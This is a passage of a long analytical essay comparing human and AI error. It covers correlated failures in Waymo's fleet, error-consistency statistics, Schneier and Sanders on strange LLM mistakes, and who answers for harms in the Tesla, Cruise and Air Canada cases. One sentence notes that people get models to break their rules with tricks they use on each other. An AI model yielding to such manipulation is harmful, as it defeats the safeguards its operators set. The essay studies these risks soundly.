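Raghavan and Nikhil Garg, who helped establish the case against monoculture, have since questioned how researchers measure it. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 60% of the questions in a test right. If they are independent and every question is equally hard, they should both be right or both be wrong on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are easy, and each model gets 90% of those right, while the other half are hard, and each gets 30% right. Each model is still 60% accurate and neither influences the other, but they will now both be right or both be wrong on 70% of questions.

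Jo and colleagues reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

Their next experiment undermines the comforting conclusion. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the method detected almost no excess agreement. When they added other companies' models, the agreement among OpenAI's reappeared. The method infers which questions are hard from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, it classifies those questions as hard. The more complete a monoculture is, the harder it is to detect, and Jo and colleagues can't say which explanation fits the data.

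An applicant whom every firm rejects has no job, whether her case is hard or the models share a flaw, and the variance formula counts both as correlation. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Replacing the models with recruiters will help her if her case is hard only for language models, but not if it is hard for everyone. So the most useful comparison is with people judging the same cases, which is what proponents of the human-baseline objection call for.

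### Waymo's fleet as a test of the single fix

The best reply to the critics is Defant's point that one software repair reaches every copy. Waymo's driverless fleet is a good test of this, because Waymo owns every car and can update them all. None of the cases that follow changes the fleet's low average crash rate on city streets.

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a news aggregator's report and not a first-hand account, says that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. Stopping is usually the cautious choice for one car that can't work out how to proceed, but when dozens stop together they block the streets and can endanger the city. Human drivers faced the same dark lights, and some surely drove badly, but they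 didn't all stall.

California has since made use of the fleets' uniformity. Under the rules described in the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, driverless cars must leave an area and stay out of it when officials close it to them during an emergency. Nobody could clear human drivers from a district so quickly, but a driverless car that has already stalled can't leave.

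In the school-bus case, a single software update created the fault. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. According to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, a release it deployed widely in mid-September 2025 changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The software began to classify cars that had stopped for a bus as being in its way, so they drove on. All 3,067 driverless cars had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 police citations over seven weeks and no collisions.

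Its engineers found the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident. Retraining 3,067 human drivers that fast would be very hard, but that many drivers would also be very unlikely to all start passing school buses in the same month.

Updating a few cars first limits the damage from a fault, but might not have revealed this one. If Waymo had put the new software in 5% of its fleet, those cars would have received about 0.6 citations in seven weeks, too few for anyone to notice.

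The fix reached every car without solving the whole problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The timing alone doesn't show that the repair worked badly. The fault had existed for about eight weeks before the repair was complete, and the inquiry opened about 50 weeks later, so most incidents would have come after the repair even if it had prevented four out of five. But Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. If the incidents stopped then too, the later ones all happened within about 19 weeks, and the repair can't have prevented more than about 60% of the incidents that would otherwise have occurred in that time. Waymo seems to have needed several months and further changes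 after the official fix in November 2025 to solve the problem.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Five happened in Phoenix on 19 April and seven around San Francisco on 18 May, so 12 of the 13 fell on two days. Independent errors would almost never cluster like that. The seven cars in May drove between the cones that closed the lane, because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards or didn't recognise the construction zone. If one car is likely to make that error at a site, the next car to arrive is likely to make it too.

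Waymo took its cars off the freeways, recalled 3,871 of them, and by 29 June had put new software in all its driverless cars. Its next recall filing lists eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (AutoSpies, 2026). That is 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The rate per mile may have fallen, since Waymo expanded its California service in August, but the repair clearly hadn't done what Waymo said it would.

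California's freeway ban followed on 11 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* describes two incidents behind the order. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The order covers both driverless testing and passenger service, and it lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The state noted that the incidents came after earlier corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

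Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every city. On 19 November it filed a recall over the closed lanes and another over officers' hand signals. The closed-lane recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had no remedy ready, and it said nobody had been hurt (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

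Critics are right that the errors cluster. One fix can reach every copy of the software, as defenders claim, but twice the cars kept making the mistake after the fix had reached all of them. Withdrawal worked immediately on California's freeways, where a single order removed all of these cars. No government could do that to its worst human drivers.

Withdrawing robotaxis causes little disruption while they are a small part of the traffic. If one company's cars carried a third of a city's commuters, taking them off the freeways overnight would severely disrupt travel, and regulators would hesitate to do it. Not every developer can withdraw or repair its product, either. When a company publishes a language model for anyone to download, each user has a separate copy, and a correction reaches only users who install it.

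### Scoring people and machines on the same cases

To settle the question, researchers should measure how strongly errors correlate among people and among models making the same important decisions. Mammograms would be a good choice because archives hold thousands of scans with known later diagnoses. Researchers could give 1,000 of them to 50 radiologists from different hospitals and to every screening program on the market, then compare how often two radiologists miss the same cancer with how often two programs do. If the figures were close, the argument from monoculture would have little force in breast screening. If programs shared misses far more often, a health service would know what it would lose by replacing one of its two readers with software.

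For hiring, researchers could send the same applications to recruiters at 20 firms and to 20 models, after a separate panel had agreed on which applicants were suitable. They could then compare the share of suitable applicants rejected by every recruiter with the share rejected by every model. Counting all the applicants whom everybody rejects, as in the simulation by Kim and colleagues, mixes suitable applicants with unsuitable ones.

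Police records already give the date of each human crash, so analysts could work out how much more a city's daily total varies than it would if crashes were independent. Ice, fog and holiday weekends will put that excess well above zero. Waymo could publish its incidents, including those with no collision, by date, place and software version, so that anyone could make the same calculation for its cars.

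Regulators will never learn much from past records about a shared failure that hasn't happened yet, so they would have to provoke one. They could require a company to run 100 cars in a closed test town, then switch off all the traffic lights without warning and time how long an ambulance takes to cross. Human drivers could take the same test on another day. If the company's cars let the ambulance through about as fast as the human drivers did, the company would have answered the hardest part of the objection, at least for power cuts.

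## Mistakes that people do not expect

Critics also worry about failures that nobody thinks of, because hospitals, courts and police forces have built their checks around the mistakes people make. Switching off the traffic lights in a test town would reveal only a failure that someone had already thought of. Amodei's remark that models hallucinate less than people, but in more surprising ways, points to the same problem. Such unexpected failures would explain how the machine in the invented hospital could make fewer errors than the radiologists and still harm more patients.

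### Checks built for human error

Schneier and Sanders list some of these checks in their January 2025 essay. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one, and they count the instruments afterwards.

Such checks work because people can roughly guess when others will go wrong. Someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make more, people err more when they are tired or distracted, and people who are out of their depth will often say so. Schneier and Sanders argue that large language models give none of these warnings. The models' errors seem to come at random times and on any subject, so a model may be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

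An example shows why this would matter. Suppose the hospital's staff have time to recheck one reading in five and catch every mistake in the readings they recheck. They choose blurred scans, readings from the end of a night shift, and those where the radiologist hesitated. If 60% of the radiologists' mistakes are in that fifth, the staff catch 60% of them. If the machine's mistakes are spread evenly over all its readings, the same amount of rechecking catches only 20%.

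Schneier and Sanders suggest two remedies. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. Users could also ask a model the same question several times in slightly different words, which a person wouldn't put up with, and combine the answers.

### Which parts of the argument still hold

The claim that errors are scattered at random looks weakest. If it were true, different models would make the same mistakes only by chance, which is not what Kim and colleagues found. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also found patterns in the errors made in everyday reasoning. It changed single words in simple problems in ways that altered the right answer. People and models could both work out when a bowl of soup would get warmer, but both did worse when the soup was on a table and would get colder. The mistakes were very consistent across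 the language models tested.

Errors can follow a pattern and still surprise people who don't know the pattern. Whether they follow one matters for the second remedy, asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time. If its mistakes vary at random from one attempt to the next, taking the majority of three answers cuts the error rate to 2.8%. If it always fails on the same tenth of questions, the error rate stays at 10%, and the repeated answer will look more trustworthy than it is.

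Some of the errors also look fairly human. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted the wrong answers that people and language models gave on 56 reasoning tasks. The models' errors fell into much the same categories as people's, although the order in which information was presented had a weaker and less consistent effect on the models. This similarity is useful to someone designing a check, but two decision-makers can make the same types of mistake on completely different cases.

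The claim about confidence is partly out of date. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions chosen to be difficult for AI. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, declined 52% and got 26% wrong. So a developer can teach a model to say that it doesn't know. But the newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so the fact that it gave an answer was poor evidence that the answer was right.

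Forecasting gives better evidence of progress. AI systems have roughly matched superforecasters on the Brier score, which they could not have done if they had attached the same confidence to every forecast. But these systems were built to produce probabilities, and a doctor reading a chatbot's fluent paragraph may not be given a probability.

### Guessing what a model can do

In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people decide which questions to trust a model with. They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how seeing an answer to one question changes what people expect on another. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one on the questions people choose to give it, because people trust it with too much.

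An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Out of 100 questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Would answer correctly | 60 | 85 |
| People trust it with | 50 | 95 |
| Correct answers people use | 48 | 81 |
| Wrong answers people use | 2 | 14 |

People know the weaker model's limits and mostly avoid giving it tasks it can't do. They have seen the stronger model do difficult mathematics, so they assume it can do nearly everything. The stronger model is clearly better when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but people are better off with the weaker model when the harm is more than 2.75 times the good.

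Also in 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in Nature that larger models, trained more thoroughly to follow instructions, were less reliable in some ways. They tested several families of models on tasks such as sums, anagrams and geography. The newer models got more answers right, but even on the easiest questions they made enough mistakes that people still had to check their answers. They also gave plausible wrong answers to questions that older models had avoided. People asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones.

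Both studies tested models that are now far behind the best, as did *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), which used Japanese quiz questions. GPT-4o frequently missed one that 67% of people got right. The answer was "lantern", and in the example shown the model gave "torch". A quiz player wouldn't have expected the model to fail there, but the mistake is easy to understand, and anyone who knew the right answer would spot it.

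Vafa and colleagues' argument is weaker for better models, but it still applies. If the stronger model in the example got 97 questions right and people trusted it with all 100, the weaker model would be preferable only if a wrong answer did more than 49 times as much harm as a right one does good. That ratio is unlikely for travel advice but plausible for some medical decisions.

### Measuring whether two decision-makers fail on the same cases

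Error consistency is the extent to which two decision-makers agree on which cases they get right and wrong, beyond what chance predicts. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it for comparing people with image-recognition programs. They adapted an older statistic, Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between raters:

κ = (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

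*O* is the observed share of cases that both get right or both get wrong. *E* is the share expected if their errors were independent. If they get shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the cases right, then

*E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Suppose two radiologists read the same 1,000 scans and each misreads 100, including 40 that both misread. Each is wrong alone on 60, so they disagree on 120 scans and agree on 880, which makes *O* 0.88. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the scans. So κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A κ of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that they misread exactly the same scans. When both are equally accurate, κ equals the correlation between their errors.

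Geirhos and colleagues showed ten people images for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among 16 categories, such as cat or car. Some images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The researchers used κ to measure how often two observers were right or wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. On the combined images, κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between people and a standard program. Between that program and another designed to resemble the brain, it was 0.711. A program from 2012 was slightly more consistent with people than either, at 0.080, so eight years of improvement in accuracy had not made the programs' errors more like people's.

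The gap has since narrowed on some tests. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, found agreement of 0.15 to 0.45 between newer vision models and people. On a 2026 test of visual grouping, or how people see separate shapes as belonging together, the strongest models reached 0.54 to 0.59. Pairs of people averaged 0.489, so these models agreed with people at least as well as a typical person did. One task can't show that the gap has closed everywhere, and the paper's title, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), suggests the opposite.

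Other comparisons still find differences between models and people. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that the models' error patterns on six chart-reading tests were reliably distinguishable from people's, though the best model it tested was GPT-4V, which is now old. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), which covers a decade of programs that describe pictures, found that the newest sometimes rely on different parts of a picture than people do.

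*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that error consistency (κ) is forced towards 0 as a model approaches perfect accuracy. Suppose a radiologist misreads 100 of 1,000 scans and a machine misreads ten, all of which the radiologist also misreads. The radiologist made every mistake the machine made, so none of the machine's mistakes is strange, yet κ is only 0.17. A low κ is therefore good evidence of strange errors only when the machine and the person are about equally accurate. Some researchers rescale κ between the limits that accuracy sets, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes.

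### A police officer's signal

A recall that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 shows how an unfamiliar error can get past an ordinary check. According to AutoSpies' account of the federal filing, one of the officers directing traffic by hand at a junction on 8 May signalled a driverless Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle.

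Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report by Waymo that probably describes the same crash, although the day is blacked out. At about 10 a.m. in Austin, an officer directed the other car into the junction, and the Waymo, moving at 8 mph, slowed to give way but too late. Tow trucks removed both cars, and Waymo reported no injuries. The report doesn't mention the blocked view, so someone reading it alone would learn that the Waymo had gone when it shouldn't have, but not why.

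A police officer directing traffic signals one line of cars to stop, sees it stop, and turns to the next. This is a sensible check with human drivers, because a driver who has stopped has almost certainly understood and will remember the instruction if a lorry passes in between. In this case, the driverless car stopped and then moved off. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow an officer instead. Rivers counts stopping for the police among the things people manage "pretty reliably", which is surely right, though he doesn't say how often human drivers misunderstand an officer.

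Waymo's earlier school-bus recall also concerned cars that stopped and then set off too soon, according to its filing with NHTSA. The two faults may have had different software causes, but anyone who knew about the first one had a reason to test whether the cars would stay stopped for other people and vehicles.

One low-speed collision makes no difference to Waymo's low crash rate, but such cases shouldn't be dismissed as exotic. In a July letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described driverless cars entering active emergency scenes and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It said that emergency scenes are not "rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

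### Getting used to the machine's mistakes

Defenders of AI can reply that people will learn where machines fail, just as they learned where people fail. The checks that Schneier and Sanders admire support this reply. Hospitals mark the limb to be operated on because competent surgeons have operated on the wrong one, and count instruments because surgeons have left them inside patients. Someone who had never heard of such mistakes would find them as bizarre as a chatbot's advice to put glue on pizza.

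Schneier and Sanders answer that people rarely make random, incomprehensible mistakes, that such mistakes often indicate a more serious problem, and that we tend not to let people who make them be decision-makers. This is true of someone who thinks cabbages eat goats, but not of the surgeon, who may be excellent. They also concede that some strange behaviour in language models has a human counterpart. Rewording a question changes a model's answer, but it also changes opinion poll results, and people get models to break their rules with some of the tricks they use on one another.

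So people do make bizarre mistakes, which weakens the claim that machines are uniquely strange. But surgeons have had generations to learn what strange mistakes surgical teams make, while the users of a new AI system start without that experience.

People could learn to expect a model's mistakes faster if they shared reports of them. Suppose a model fails on an unusual drug combination that comes up once in 10,000 cases, and each doctor handles 5,000 cases a year. A doctor working alone will encounter the error about once every two years and may not recognise it. A hundred doctors who share reports will encounter it about 50 times a year. Sharing works particularly well for machines because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, whereas one tired radiologist's mistakes are little help in predicting another's.

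Waymo's record is mixed. Although its cars share everything, they kept entering closed freeway lanes after a repair in June that was supposed to stop them. According to The Straits Times, the hand-signal update reached the last cars on 6 November, almost exactly six months after the crash. No similar crash has come to light since, but hand signals are uncommon and only a few weeks have passed.

Users' knowledge of a model's errors can also become outdated. When a developer replaces the model, some old errors disappear and new ones may appear, but users will keep checking for the old ones. A hospital that wants its staff to learn a system's weaknesses has a reason to update it less often, even if each update would make it slightly more accurate.

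### A second reader that fails differently

A better reply is that strange errors can be an advantage. Two radiologists who overlook the same faint tumours are poor checks on each other, but a machine that overlooks different ones could catch what they missed.

To see how much this could help, suppose a radiologist and a second reader each misread 100 of 1,000 scans. A specialist settles every disagreement correctly, so a mistake gets through only when both readers make it. The table applies the κ values above to these scans. None of those values comes from mammograms, so the figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

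| Second reader | κ with the radiologist | Scans the specialist must settle | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, on Geirhos and colleagues' images | 0.068 | 168 | 16 |
| Another person, on the same images | 0.331 | 120 | 40 |
| Strongest models, on the grouping test | 0.54 to 0.59 | 74 to 82 | 59 to 63 |
| Another person, on the grouping test | 0.489 | 92 | 54 |

With the unhumanlike program, fewer than half as many mistakes get through as with a second person, but there are 40% more disagreements to settle. The models that err like people offer no such benefit. Schneier and Sanders's proposal to train models towards human-like mistakes would therefore make a machine easier to supervise but a worse second reader.

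The benefit depends on the two readers working separately. A radiologist who sees the machine's answer first may repeat its mistakes, as happened in the experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions. The benefit also depends on the specialist, who may side with the machine when its mistake is plausible.

This reply therefore works for breast screening, where a second person already reads many scans and has time to do it independently. It doesn't help the officer at the junction in Austin, who has no second driver to consult, or a patient alone with a chatbot. Nor does it help when the machine replaces the only reader and a tired colleague merely approves its work.

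### Testing the people who check

None of the studies so far measures how often people catch a machine's mistakes compared with a person's, under the same conditions. A hospital with an archive of scans and later diagnoses could find out:

1. Radiologists and the AI system read the same scans separately, and researchers put all the readings into the same format.
2. Checkers receive a mixture of readings, each with its scan, and the normal amount of time for each one. Mistakes appear as often as they do in practice, because people who expect many mistakes look harder.
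3. Half of the checkers know whether a person or a machine wrote each reading, and the other half don't.
4. Researchers count the mistakes that checkers catch, and also the correct readings that they wrongly change.
5. The same checkers repeat the test with new scans after three months of working with the system.

The test wouldn't have to be very large. If checkers caught 50% of human mistakes and 40% of the machine's, researchers would need about 390 mistakes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more because each checker would see many of them. At the error rates in the invented hospital, collecting 390 of each would take about 7,800 readings by radiologists and 13,000 by the machine. Researchers could detect a gap as wide as 60% against 20% with fewer than 30 mistakes of each kind.

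The closed test town could also be used to compare responses to police signals. An officer would stop 100 driverless cars one at a time, a lorry would pass between the officer and each car, and observers would count how many cars moved off before the officer waved them on. A hundred volunteers in ordinary cars would take the same test on another day.

If hospital checkers caught equal shares of human and machine mistakes, and the mistakes were equally severe, the hospital could choose between radiologists and the machine on error rates alone. If they caught a smaller share of the machine's mistakes at first but an equal share after three months, the hospital would know how long to pay for extra checks after each major update.

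## Who answers for a machine's mistake

However good the checks are, some mistakes will get through and hurt people. Critics argue that a machine with the same error rate as a person would still not be equivalent to one, because you can question a doctor who errs, sue her, end her career or forgive her, and you can do none of this to a machine. The same is true of a scalpel, so it is more useful to ask whether the people and companies behind an AI system can do what we expect of a person who has made a mistake.

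In 1994 Charles Vincent, Magi Young and Angela Phillips published a survey of 227 British patients and relatives who were taking legal action over medical care. They wanted to stop the same thing happening to others, to be compensated, to learn what had gone wrong and why, and to make the staff or the hospital account for it. Accountability therefore has four purposes, and a company may serve one well and another badly.

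### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines undermine the usual way of deciding who is responsible:

1. We hold makers and operators responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do.
2. A machine that learns from experience may do things that nobody could have predicted, even in principle.
3. It would then be unfair to hold its maker or operator responsible.
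4. So society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, meaning harms for which nobody is fairly answerable.

The third step is too quick. A hospital can't predict which nurse will give the wrong dose on which night, but it knows that somebody will, and we blame it if it takes no precautions. After its cars drove into construction zones in April 2026, Waymo couldn't know which site would be next, but it knew that the cars made this kind of mistake. A gap in responsibility remains only when a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and the machine fails in a way nobody had thought of. Human actions can leave the same kind of gap. If a driver with no medical history has a first seizure at the wheel and kills a pedestrian, nobody is to blame.

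The main philosophical reply to Matthias is that the law can close the gap by deciding in advance who will pay. Employers already pay for harm their staff carelessly cause at work, and in many places a dog's owner pays when it bites someone, even if it had never bitten anyone before. Nobody has to show that the employer or the owner could have prevented the harm. Matthias claimed that makers could be neither "morally responsible" nor liable for what a learning machine does. The reply seems decisive on liability, but it doesn't answer his claim about moral responsibility, because someone can owe money for a harm without having done anything wrong.

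Making a company pay for every injury its machines are involved in could also keep useful machines off the market. Suppose human drivers are at fault in half of their injury crashes, and their insurers pay only for those, or 50 out of every 100. A fleet with Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes would have 18 over the same distance, and its company would pay for all of them, still far fewer than 50. A company whose fleet was only 10% safer than human drivers would pay for 90. The rule would therefore discourage companies from deploying the slightly safer cars that Kalra and Groves wanted on the roads early, while having little effect on very safe fleets.

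### The nearest human

Sometimes the wrong person takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a passage quoted by EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, she writes that the moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who may have had little control over what happened.

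In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but she was the only person charged of the several whose decisions led to the death.

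Hospitals could easily create the same problem. In the invented hospital, the machine's readings led to 240 uncaught errors in 10,000 scans. If a radiologist had to sign off on every reading and the law blamed whoever signed, radiologists would be blamed for all 240. Under a fairer rule, blame would depend on whether the radiologist had enough time and information to spot the mistake.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. George McGee was driving a Tesla in the Florida Keys in April 2019 with Autopilot switched on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), which summarized Electrek's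 reporting, the jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

Tesla has appealed, blaming the driver's recklessness rather than any defect (Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon say the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was (Curley (2026), *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

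Outside groups also disagree about whether the award deters the right things. Business groups told the court that it could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that such awards encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

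A standard argument in the economics of law is that a company has the right incentive to prevent harm when it expects to pay for all the harm it causes. If only one victim in five wins, each award has to be five times the harm. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million for a $43 million share of the harm, or 5.7 times as much. That is about right if 18% of similar harms end in payment, and too much if most of them do. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation if it won't overturn the verdict. Tesla would then owe about $172 million, which is about right if a quarter of such harms end in payment. Neither side seems to have a good estimate of how often they do.

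### What the law now requires

Courts have readily rejected the idea that a machine is responsible for its own mistakes. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that Moffatt could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the airline's website said that nobody could claim it after travelling, and the airline refused to pay.

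In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, because the airline had failed to take reasonable care. The decision therefore doesn't make companies liable for every chatbot error. Moffatt also got no explanation for the error, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was.

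The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for people harmed by a product to get compensation and explanations. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the company refuses. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely.

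The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt and wouldn't help an applicant whom a hiring model had wrongly rejected. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. Such a defect is close to the case that worried Matthias, although member countries can remove this defence for some products.

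In California, police had no way to ticket a car without a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn and had to let it go because their forms assumed a human driver. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The law sets no fine for a notice, but a notice can have wider effects than a ticket to one driver because the DMV can restrict a whole fleet, as it did when it barred Waymo from the freeways.

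### Cruise's crash and its false report

The Cruise crash may be the AI accident that best tests what a company can and can't answer for. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman stepped into a crossing in central San Francisco against a red light and paused in the road. A Nissan hit her, threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, and drove off. Cruise says its car couldn't avoid hitting her. The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her, instead of making an emergency stop.

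Early news reports blamed the Cruise car for everything and didn't mention the Nissan. Executives concentrated on correcting them, and the clip they showed journalists stopped before the Cruise car touched the woman. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging, according to an internal investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission.

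Employees briefed several government agencies that day, including NHTSA. They planned to play the full video without commentary. During the NHTSA call the connection faltered, the presenter stopped the video at the moment of impact, and nobody mentioned the dragging. DMV officials later said the video they saw had also ended too early. According to second-hand accounts, one employee said something like "we dodged a bullet" when leaving the DMV meeting.

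Federal rules also required a written report of what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging drafted it. He sent it for approval to colleagues, including a senior lawyer who did know, and it went to NHTSA without any mention of the dragging. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video about an hour earlier. In a second report, a week after the first, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It included the dragging only in the third report, in November, after General Motors pressed for it.

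Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish intent to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission deserves more weight than a review Cruise commissioned itself, though a company may also admit a charge to avoid a trial.

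Cruise compensated the woman well. It paid her between $8 million and $12 million, according to *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian* (Mathews, 2024). Mathews relied on an unnamed source and says Fortune verified the settlement independently. The police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault, but the driver had fled and they were still investigating seven months later.

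The car's records also let engineering consultants explain in detail, within about ten weeks, why it had moved. But Cruise controlled those records, and regulators learned the truth later than they should have because its employees didn't volunteer it. So a machine can make a better explanation possible, but the people who control its records may have a reason to hide it.

The fines were too small to deter much. Cruise received a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA, but it had recorded $9.2 billion in losses since 2016. Losing public trust and its California permit did Cruise far more harm. General Motors cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion, replaced nearly all its managers, and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

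Cruise did worst at answering to the woman herself. Seven months after the crash, a spokesperson said that employees' hearts were still with her. A driver who had stopped could have visited her and apologised.

### How often people answer for their mistakes

In medicine, people rarely answer for their mistakes, though the critics' argument assumes they usually do. In a 1991 study, Russell Localio and colleagues used reviewers' judgements of more than 30,000 patient records from New York hospitals. The reviewers had identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, and only eight had filed a malpractice claim. After adjusting for how they had chosen the records, the researchers estimated that about 1.5% of such patients filed claims. A later study of Utah and Colorado found that 97% of negligently injured patients didn't sue. Both studies are decades old, and reviewers often disagree about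 what counts as negligent, but the true share of patients who sue would have to be many times higher for lawsuits to be the normal response to a doctor's mistake.

Suing doesn't reliably produce the other things people want, either. In Vincent's survey, patients found fewer than 15% of the explanations they received satisfactory. In a 2020 review of 37 studies, Michelle Mello and colleagues found that most showed no significant link between a greater risk of being sued and better care.

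American judges have even less to fear from lawsuits. In 1971 Harold Stump, a judge in Indiana, approved without a hearing a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. Doctors told the girl they were removing her appendix. She found out after she had married and couldn't conceive, and she sued. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that Stump was immune, because approving the request was a judicial act, however flawed. Higher courts can reverse judges, and voters in many states can remove them, but a defendant wrongly jailed before trial usually can't win damages from the judge.

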